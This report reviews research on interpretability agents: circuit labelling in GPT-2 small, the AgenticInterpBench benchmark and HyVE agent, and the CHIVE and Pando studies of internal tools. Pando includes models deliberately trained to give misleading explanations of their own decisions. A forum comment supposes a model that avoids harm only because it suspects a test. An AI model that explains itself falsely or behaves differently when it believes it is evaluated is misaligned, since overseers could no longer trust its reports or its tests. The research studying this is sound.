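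This second tie is useful because it does not depend on a judge or on agreement with the published groups. Memory can still affect it, because a system that has memorized the IOI circuit can reproduce the published groups and get their score. The swap score also measures only the grouping, so a system could put the three name movers together and describe them wrongly without lowering its score.

The score itself has weaknesses. The published groups for Colored Objects get only 0.02, and on Acronyms the best groupings from both methods score almost twice as high as the published one. The published groups may be poor, but heads with the same function may also not be interchangeable. The 11 heads in Colored Objects that copy the answer are spread over layers 10 to 21, and weights that work on the activations in one layer may not work on those in another. Conversely, two heads that hardly affect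 the output will seem similar whatever they do. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

They suggest using the silhouette score to choose among repeated runs. On four of the five tasks, groupings with a higher silhouette score tended to agree better with the published ones, with rank correlations from 0.32 to 0.74. On Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03. Runs differ enough to make choosing worthwhile. On Acronyms, the agent's average was −0.02 and its best grouping scored 0.30. But the one-shot method's best grouping also scored 0.30, so repeated one-shot runs could give the same result without an agent.

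### The circuit can change too

Haklay and colleagues took the list of units as given. Researchers usually have to find the circuit first, and the results of this step also vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the model, the sampled inputs and the chosen settings. It notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain or stable their circuits are.

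*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much a circuit in GPT-2 small changed when the researcher made different but defensible choices, such as rewording the prompt or ablating the rest of the model differently. The circuits scored 0.27 (lower is more stable), against 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so they contain real information about the model. But circuits from different choices agreed in how they functioned barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.01). The result covers one model and one task.

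The procedure in *Certified Circuits* (2026) can make circuits more stable. It repeats the search on many randomly thinned versions of the data and keeps only the parts that turn up often enough. Forty repeats with different random seeds on 100 ImageNet classes gave very similar circuits. The same approach might help an agent discard the parts of a circuit that appear only under some settings before it uses tool calls on them.

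Even the best-known circuit is incomplete. The original IOI paper reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when the rest of the model was replaced by average values. Variengien, a co-author of that paper, later retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. The results suggested that many more paths through the model matter than the paper describes, and that nobody has a short description of them. An agent could therefore match every published role and still miss part of how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary".

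### Is revising a hypothesis an advantage?

Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's ability to test and refine its hypotheses as a key advantage that their scores can't capture. The agent did run sensible experiments on head 9.9. It tried verbs other than "gave", changed the order of the names, added a third person, and replaced the people with a company and its client. It concluded that the head works only for human names. The published role doesn't mention this limit, so the claim doesn't affect the judge's score, whether or not it is right.

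The same record also contains errors that the score does not reflect. To test other verbs, the agent wrote three sentences of different lengths but requested the attention at the same token position in each, so it probably measured at least one of them at the wrong word. In its final answer, it reported that patching did not transfer specific names, and inferred that the head carries information about position rather than identity. But it also reported that the logit lens gave the right name a probability near 1, which is hard to explain if the head's output does not identify the name. The patch may have had little effect because the other name movers were still copying the original name. The judge would probably match this answer to "name mover" anyway.

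Studies of other research agents suggest that such errors are common. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief because a test had refuted it in only 26%. The 26% figure is hard to interpret because a run may contain no refutation, but the 68% figure is a good reason not to assume that more experiments lead to better conclusions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) found that agents sometimes accept their results despite contradictory evidence, as the agent seems to have done with head 9.9.

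*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) traces a failure of this kind to one step. The models could find a decisive piece of evidence in a long experimental record and interpret it, but they could not work out what each of their hypotheses predicted in light of it. An agent with this weakness can keep a wrong hypothesis even after running the right experiment. For circuits, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* likewise attributes most failures to hypothesis testing, since stronger models usually propose reasonable hypotheses.

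The ability to revise is therefore a difference between the two methods, but nobody has shown that it was an advantage here. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a protocol that would make this easier to check, in which an agent has to log each hypothesis, test and change of belief as a separate step. Haklay and colleagues' agent already writes down its hypotheses in every round, so researchers could use its leading hypothesis after the first round and its final description to predict how the head behaves on new sentences, and see whether the final description predicts better. If it does not, the 14 tool calls per unit were wasted, even if the experiments looked sensible.

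## Circuits with known answers: AgenticInterpBench and HyVE

Published circuits are unreliable answer keys because their labels can be wrong and, as Haklay and colleagues found, a language model may have memorised them. Khan, Kohli and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) by using small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. They labelled each part with its role in the program to create a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench. Their agent, HyVE, labelled up to 79% of the parts correctly and worked out up to 83% of the tasks, depending on which language model it ran on. Its causal tests seem to have helped, at least with two of the four models. But the comparison didn't include a one-shot method, and some of the scores are easier to reach than they look.

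### From a program to a trained transformer

The programs are in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does, and others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns such a program directly into transformer weights. In its main example, the model outputs at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer writes 1 for every "x" and 0 for every other token, and a later attention head averages those values over the positions so far.

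Compiled transformers are very different from ordinary ones because most of their weights are zero and each program variable has its own directions in the activations. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used compiled models as templates and trained new transformers to carry out the same steps with more realistic weights.

The training works by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the model is running on c, x, a, and the output of its first MLP layer comes from a run on x, c, x instead. If that layer really detects "x", the rest of the model should now behave as if the signal were 1, 0, 1 and output 1, 1/2 and 2/3. If the swap involves a head with no role in the program, the output should stay at 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Training reduces the sum of three errors:

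loss = error after swapping a part that has a role + w × error after swapping a part that has none + error on ordinary inputs

The weight w sets how strictly training keeps other parts out of the computation. When Gupta and colleagues left out the middle term, parts that were supposed to do nothing affected the output.

Khan and colleagues used 84 of these models, leaving out two for the IOI task. The 84 circuits have 163 components. The researchers traced each one back to the line of the program it carries out, then gave it a tag and a one-sentence role. Here are the five tags, with counts from the dataset's page on Hugging Face:

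| Tag | What the component does | Type | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position, for example by squaring it | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP layer | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of a token and outputs yes or no | MLP layer | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions as a count or fraction | Attention head | 32 |
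| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

The counts make the tags easier to guess than they seem. Always answering "mapper" would be right for 72 of 163 components, or 44%. Each tag belongs to only one type of component, so a better rule is to answer "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every attention head. This would be right for 104 components, or 64%, without running the model.

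The tags and role descriptions were new, so no model could have memorised them. But the programs already existed, and Lindner and colleagues had explained the "x" example part by part in 2023. Anyone can now download the annotations for all 84 circuits, so future models may train on them.

### HyVE on the fraction of "x" tokens

HyVE receives the list of components in the circuit and up to five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it goes through these steps:

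1. It plans what to observe, writes Python code to do so, and summarises the results. It may not intervene on the model yet.
2. It proposes a hypothesis that should fit what it observed.
3. It plans and runs a causal test, such as activation patching, and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.
4. After a refutation it proposes another hypothesis, up to three in total. If none survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative answer.

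Once it has worked through all the components, HyVE tags them, describes their roles and infers the task of the whole circuit.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, HyVE compared the outputs of the "x" model's first MLP layer for different tokens. The outputs for "x" were about 2.65 away from those for other tokens, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart from each other. HyVE hypothesised that the layer detects "x". It then replaced the layer's output on an "x" with its output on another token, and did the same in reverse. The model's answer moved 97% of the way in one direction and 99% in the other. Both HyVE's tag, "indicator", and its description of the task as a running proportion were correct.

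One version of its account of the attention head correctly said that the head computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mostly to "x" tokens. With equal attention to c, x and a, the head averages 0, 1 and 0 to get 1/3, which is the right answer. If "x" got twice as much attention as each of the others, the average would be 1/2.

HyVE's planned test could not catch this mistake. It would have replaced the head's output with an average value and checked whether the running fraction got worse, which would happen whether or not the head attends to all positions equally. Looking at the attention weights would have shown whether it does.

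### Four backbones

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on three proprietary models and on Qwen-3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They had GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro score the role and task descriptions and kept the lower of the two scores. A role description scored 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

| Backbone | Correct tags | Role descriptions | Correct tasks | Code that ran | Cost per task |
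|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | – |

Both judges were also backbones in the comparison, but this probably didn't change their ranking. Each judge scored its own model's task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did, yet both put Gemini first, Claude second and GPT-5.4 third. The judges' scores also agreed well with human ratings (a kappa of 0.75 for roles and 0.86 for tasks, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

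The tags hardly distinguish the backbones. Qwen's 67% is only three points above the rule that uses only the component type, and even Claude is just 15 points above it. Role descriptions are harder to guess, and the best backbone scored 0.59 on them.

Task accuracy varies much more, but it may be a poor measure of interpretability. HyVE sees examples of the task and is instructed to trust them over its own findings if the two conflict. More than 30 of the tasks apply one simple function to each element, such as squaring it, doubling it or checking whether it is prime. A language model can often recognise these functions from a few examples without looking inside the transformer. Qwen's 25% is surprisingly low for such tasks, possibly because its wrong hypotheses about the components led it away from an answer that the examples made obvious.

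### Removing parts of the loop

The study's closest thing to a simple baseline is HyVE with some steps removed. One version skipped the causal tests and went straight from its first hypothesis to the final answer. Another skipped the observation step but still proposed and tested hypotheses.

| Backbone | Tasks: full | Tasks: no tests | Tasks: no observation | Tags: full | Tags: no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
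| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Without the tests, Gemini got about 12 fewer of the 84 tasks right, Claude about eight and GPT-5.4 about three. The result for Gemini is the most convincing. When Khan and colleagues repeated the full procedure three times on 31 of the tasks, Gemini's task accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point, compared with 5 for Claude and 4 for GPT-5.4. Claude's drop of 10 points is probably real, but GPT-5.4's drop of 3 could easily be noise. Leaving out the observation step hurt Claude's results more than leaving out the tests, so careful observation may matter as much as testing.

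This is better evidence for a loop than most agent studies provide, because the backbone stays the same. But it doesn't separate the benefit of testing from the benefit of more compute, since the version without tests does less work and has less evidence. That version also isn't a one-shot method, because the agent still chooses what to observe.

The study lacks a one-shot baseline with fixed evidence. Haklay and colleagues used one for published circuits, and the agent had no consistent advantage over it. An even simpler baseline would show the backbone model only the examples and ask it to name the task. If this baseline matched Gemini's 83%, that score would not be evidence that HyVE had interpreted any circuit. The baseline might also beat the version of HyVE without tests, whose unchecked hypotheses could be misleading.

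Some automatic methods don't use a language model agent. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network on about 533,000 pairs of compiled transformers and programs. Given the weights of a new compiled transformer, the network produced a program that behaved the same as the original program in 73% of cases, although only 26% matched it word for word. The network probably wouldn't work on AgenticInterpBench without retraining, because compiled weights are mostly zeros, unlike the weights of trained models.

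A newer method, from Huang, Bakalova and colleagues' *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), comes closer. It rewrites a trained transformer as a very large equivalent program, then deletes and simplifies parts as long as the program still matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. This often produced short, readable programs from small transformers that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, but it failed on transformers that could not. Khan and colleagues did not compare HyVE with this method. A comparison would need an extra step to turn each line of the program into a role, which a single call to a language model could probably do.

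### Claude Code finds the task without the tests

Khan and colleagues also compared HyVE with Claude Code on 31 tasks with 55 components. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same information, but Claude Code had no set procedure to follow. Their task accuracy was the same, about 77%. HyVE did better on tags and role descriptions, and 94% of its code ran, compared with 69% of Claude Code's.

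Claude Code ran a causal test on only 15 of the 31 tasks. On another 12 it relied on observations alone, and on the remaining four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the transformer. Khan and colleagues conclude that Claude Code often gives explanations without checking that the components play the roles it describes. The result also supports the suspicion that task accuracy doesn't depend much on understanding the circuit, because Claude Code skipped causal tests on about half of the tasks and still matched HyVE, which is required to run them. HyVE's higher score on the components is therefore the better argument for its fixed procedure.

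### Where the loop breaks

To find out which step fails, Khan and colleagues rated HyVE's work on 17 components by hand. For each of the three proprietary models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed, compared with only seven for Qwen. Qwen tended to start from a valid but vague observation and add unsupported details, such as a special role for one neuron.

In one example, from a model that detects spam keywords, the agent observed that an MLP layer was strongly active at every position and that a few neurons dominated its output. It concluded that the layer detects spam patterns by collecting information from earlier tokens. Nothing in the observation suggested this, and an MLP layer can't do it alone because it processes each position separately. The planned test, which was to patch the layer on spam words and disable one neuron, would not have checked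 this claim, so the agent could have kept the unsupported part of its hypothesis after a successful test.

Such incomplete tests were common even with strong backbone models. On a scale where 2 means the test addresses the whole hypothesis, GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. These ratings are less reliable than the others because the two human raters agreed only moderately on whether a test was sound.

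GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only 52% of its code worked, so many of its tests never produced a usable result. This may explain why removing the tests hurt GPT-5.4's performance so little. GPT-5.4 also left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other two proprietary models did. Claude's plans were weaker, but its code nearly always ran.

Many of the errors were programming mistakes. The agents mixed up array dimensions, misused the supplied functions, or miscounted positions because every sequence begins with a special marker. Better tools could fix much of this without any improvement in reasoning. But working code is not enough if the test can't distinguish the hypothesis from a similar one, as with the head that averages over all positions.

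### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit from a normally trained language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied how this model completes sums such as "12+30+5=". They found that the early layers don't need to exchange information about the numbers. Attention in layers 15 and 16 carries all three numbers to the last token, and the remaining layers compute the answer there. A version of the model restricted to this pattern kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers.

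That work did not assign a role to each component, so Khan and colleagues selected ten components and wrote the reference roles themselves, based on interventions on 99 sums. Five are attention heads that carry a number to the last token. For example, the head for the first number puts 98% of its attention on that number, and switching it off cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%. Another component, an MLP layer, is needed for full accuracy but does not write out the answer directly.

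The other four are there to mislead the agent. Their outputs appear to contain the answer when read through the logit lens, but removing any one of them hardly affects accuracy. For the last MLP layer, the logit lens puts the correct answer among its top five tokens in 57% of sums, yet removing the layer lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

Three people rated each description, and the majority decided:

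| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best task accuracy on the small models but did by far the worst here. It often treated a signal in the logit lens as proof that a component helps produce the answer. The difference between eight and one is too large to be chance, but the difference between eight and six could be. The best backbone on a benchmark of small circuits can therefore be a poor choice for a real circuit.

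Claude's work on head 1 in layer 16 is the study's clearest example of a useful revision. The head attends mostly to the third number, and HyVE first hypothesised that it was the main route for that number. Switching the head off made no difference, which refuted the hypothesis. HyVE then proposed that the head was a backup and switched it off together with two other heads that carry the same number. Accuracy fell much further than when only the other two were off. In the researchers' own tests, it fell from 41% to 12%.

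A fixed set of tests that removes one head at a time would have made this head look irrelevant. A fixed set could also remove groups of heads, but someone would have to choose the groups, and even ten components have 120 possible groups of three. Here the agent used a surprising result to choose a better experiment. Khan and colleagues did not run HyVE without its tests on this circuit, so it is unclear how many of the eight correct descriptions depended on such revisions.

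### One small program per model

The artificial circuits average fewer than two components, and the largest has ten. Gupta and colleagues warn that their models are very small and each carry out only one algorithm, so results may not hold for large language models. They also note that InterpBench, unlike FIND, is not suitable for evaluating descriptions in words, and that its networks are about as simple as FIND's functions. Khan and colleagues' annotations make it possible to score such descriptions, but the networks are still just as simple.

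The training also removes backups, which make real circuits hard to explain. For most of the models, Gupta and colleagues swapped several unused parts at once to stop them from acting as backups. The addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, by contrast, has two backup heads for one number. An agent can do well on AgenticInterpBench without working out that a component matters only when others fail, which may be one reason Gemini's results did not carry over.

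The known answers are not exact either. In InterpBench's main model for computing the fraction of "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the official circuit with average values. The correct outputs all lie between 0 and 1, but none of the model's outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 84% stayed within 0.25. This suggests that parts with no official role still contribute something, even if only a constant amount. It doesn't prove that the circuit is wrong, because replacing many parts at once can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with their normal function.

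A circuit can also have more than one valid explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) extends the argument to large language models and proves that very different circuits can account equally well for one task. Training a model to follow a chosen program narrows the possibilities but may not leave only one. An agent could then lose points for a description that is true of the network but differs from the program. Scoring descriptions by how well they predict the results of new interventions would give credit to such a description as well as to one that matches the program.

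## Do internal tools help an agent predict a model's behaviour? CHIVE and Pando

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. Two studies from 2026 applied this test to tools that look inside language models, and most of the tools failed. In CHIVE, agents that could read a model's activations predicted its behaviour no better than agents that saw only its text. In Pando, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by about three to five points in most comparisons, and the other internal tools did not reliably improve it. Both studies test whether access to a model's internals helps, which is one of the two advantages an interpretability agent is supposed to have. They do not test the other, which is that the agent can choose its own experiments.

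### How CHIVE finds the cause of a behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from ordinary use and used an agent to find out what caused it. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
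2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters, Gemma made the mistake once in 30 with "a" and "b", and 57% of the time with "upper" and "lower". Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, so the parameter names probably caused the mistake.

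Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. The false claims are plausible because each is a hypothesis that the agent had thought worth testing. After removing vague causes, edits that did not reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

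### Tools that read activations

A second agent, the predictor, then saw one transcript and one claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- The sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each token the predictor selects, with their Neuronpedia labels.
- The natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a short description of the activation at each selected token.
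- The activation oracle answers the predictor's questions about the activations in a stretch of text.

Predictors could not edit the prompt or patch activations, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The table shows the AUC for the claims about Gemma. AUC is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
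|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

All nine scores with tools are lower than the same predictor's score with the transcript alone. When the researchers varied the number of calls and tokens for Opus, the change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Other comparisons in the paper on similar numbers of claims have intervals of about ±0.02, so the study could have missed a gain of about 0.01, but probably not a large one.

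The tools also did not help on Qwen3-8B, on the unfiltered claims, or on a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it answers. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no gain.

The tools did improve some answers. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisations. Opus at first expected this mistake to depend on the surrounding code. The NLA descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation but not decompilers, so Opus correctly switched to predicting that the snippet alone would produce the same mistake.

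In another case the NLA misled Opus. A user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known one and that changing the default would have no effect. But changing it eliminated the behaviour.

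The NLA made Opus more likely to predict "no effect" in general. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. A reader of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, asked whether the tools mostly missed the right hypothesis or suggested wrong ones. The shift towards "no effect" suggests that, at least for Opus, they more often missed the right hypothesis.

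The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever said that one caused the other. The NLA output that Opus had requested stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims checked. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could work out from the transcript.

### Training models to predict the edits

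Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. On the unfiltered claims, they did slightly better than Opus, by 0.015 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.027) and 0.033 (0.021 to 0.044) respectively. So Opus's predictions could still be improved on, at least for these two models.

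The training also helped on a task it did not include. The researchers planted a hint in the prompt, such as the user's opinion on a moral dilemma, and asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes on these dilemmas. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of cases where the hint had mattered and 9% where it had not. With hints in multiple-choice exam questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so the model still gave many false alarms.

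The models do not seem to have learned to read their own internal states. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

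### A hidden rule for buying cars

The behaviours in CHIVE have naturally occurring causes, so nobody knows their full explanations. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) instead plants the causes by fine-tuning 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. The rules cover three settings: buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the input's ten fields.

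GPT-5.1 sees ten random inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers, sometimes along with the output of one tool, and writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other inputs. Zhong and colleagues call these systems agents, but this report classes them as one-shot methods.

In one published example, the hidden rule depends only on a car's fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg). The model output yes for cars with 25, 27, 29 and 30 mpg, and no for cars with 35, 45, 55, 55, 58 and 59 mpg. GPT-5.1 also had scores for how much each field influenced the answer. Fuel economy had the highest average score, 20.7, followed by horsepower at 9.8. GPT-5.1 wrote the rule "yes if mpg is at most 32", which was right for 97% of the other cars.

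The remaining errors probably come from the gap between 30 and 35 mpg in the examples. Pando sets numeric cut-offs near the middle of a field's range, and the middle for mpg is 35. If the true rule was "under 35", the written rule fails only at 33 and 34 mpg, or about 4% of cars.

GPT-5.1 could have found this rule without any tool, because no other single field separates the four accepted cars from the six rejected ones. An irrelevant numeric field would do so by chance only 2 times in 210, or about 1%, ignoring ties. With three cars, one of them accepted, it would do so two times in three. This helps explain why, when the model gave no explanations, truthful or misleading, the best internal tool beat using examples alone by about ten points with three examples but by less than five with ten.

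Rules with several fields are harder. In another example, the rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and the influence scores ranked those three fields highest. GPT-5.1 still left out horsepower, perhaps because it had been instructed to start with a simple rule, and its accuracy was 75%.

### Truthful, misleading and missing explanations

A model's explanation of its answer may reveal its rule, which would make internal tools unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues controlled for this by training a third of the models to explain their true rule, a third to give a false rule based on other fields, and a third to give no explanation. To get an explanation, they started the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.

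| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP (gradient-based) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
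| Vote of decision trees, no language model | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a 90% interval of ±2.0 to 2.4 points. The differences between methods are more certain than those intervals suggest, because every method saw the same examples from the same models. Asking the model worked best when its explanations were truthful, but did slightly worse than using the examples alone when they were misleading. RelP kept most of its lead even with misleading explanations.

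The tools that do not use gradients in this way scored close to examples alone. The largest gap was on the truthful models, where circuit tracing scored 2.3 points lower. Zhong and colleagues also tested more variants on two of the three settings, with 160 models in each explanation group. None of the variants without direct gradient scores differed from examples alone by more than about two points.

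The plain gradient method measures how much a small change to each input token would move the answer:

score of a field = sum over its tokens of ‖∂(yes logit − no logit) ÷ ∂e‖

Here e is the vector that represents the token at the model's input, and the bars denote the length of the vector of derivatives. RelP (relevance patching) changes the rules for passing this signal back through the network. Both methods therefore estimate which parts of the input the answer depends on, which is close to what the rule-writer needs to know.

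The other tools mostly show what the input is about. A feature for car brands, for example, can be active whether or not the brand affects the decision. In a test on five of the car fields, whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient scores, but at most about 2% of the variation for the SAE methods and the logit lens.

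The baseline in the last row of the table did about as well as plain gradients without looking inside the model, which makes the gain from gradients less impressive. It draws 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a majority vote. RelP led it by 2.6 points on models without explanations, but by only 0.2 on models with misleading explanations. However, the baseline uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree, which someone auditing a real model would not know.

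RelP's advantage is clearer when scoring is based on whether the written rule names the right fields. On models without explanations, its F1 was 78%, against 68% for the vote and 62% for examples alone. Better tools built from the same ingredients may not improve much on RelP. Claude Code spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 variants, and its best system reached 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for RelP.

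Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the answer once the examples, the explanation and the new input are known. If I is 0.02, the gain can be at most 0.1, or ten points. The limit applies to an ideal predictor, which would never do worse with a tool because it could ignore the tool's output. Gemini did much worse with two of the tools in CHIVE, so a real agent can lose accuracy even when the output contains some information.

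### Immature tools or the wrong test?

The tools may have failed because nobody trained them for this job. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this argument about NLAs. An NLA has one model that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from the text. Training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction. Suppose a description mentions apologetic words and adds that the model is softening bad news. The apologetic words may be enough to identify the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction less accurate. This fits CHIVE's finding that NLA output almost never states a cause.

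A similar point applies to activation oracles, whose training questions concern hidden system prompts, yes-or-no classifications and nearby tokens, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Karvonen and colleagues suggest training the tools on CHIVE's data, which would test whether the activations contain the missing causal information.

CHIVE also did not test gradients, the only internal method that clearly helped in Pando. Gradients are easy to apply when the answer is yes or no, but harder when the behaviour is a theme in a long story. They estimate the effect of a small change to the input, so they may resemble the interventions that CHIVE ruled out. Even so, CHIVE's result covers only three kinds of activation reader, not internal tools in general.

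Earlier studies found that the same kinds of tools helped agents uncover behaviour planted by fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because such training often leaves an unusual concept in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Pando suggests that the tools don't help with every planted behaviour. Its rules are also planted, but every possible cause is visible in the input, and the difficulty is working out which one matters. Results may also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour, which *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies by reusing Pando's procedure and car models. In its tests, models with one-field rules scored 6.7 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, against 7.5 for the original Gemma, so the training affected more than decisions about cars.

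Another objection is that CHIVE favours methods that read text, because it includes only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can change. In a comment on the forum version, a co-author calls CHIVE a fair test and a negative result for the tools, but says it doesn't test the strongest case for them, which is behaviour that is hard to study from inputs and outputs. For example, a model might avoid causing serious harm only because it suspects a test, and it can be very difficult to write a version of the scenario realistic enough to remove that suspicion.

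Internal methods can answer questions other than whether an edit matters. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied where a suggestion takes effect inside a model. They told two models that the writer of a moral dilemma was in the wrong, which lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and the other's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The models often did not mention the suggestion. Activation patching showed that much of its influence passed through the question and through filler such as spaces and line breaks, which nobody could have learned from the transcript. But the method compares runs with and without the suggestion, so it requires the experiment that CHIVE's predictors had to do without.

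Tools might also suggest hypotheses that nobody would otherwise consider. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but the result still weakens the claim that these discoveries required an internal tool.

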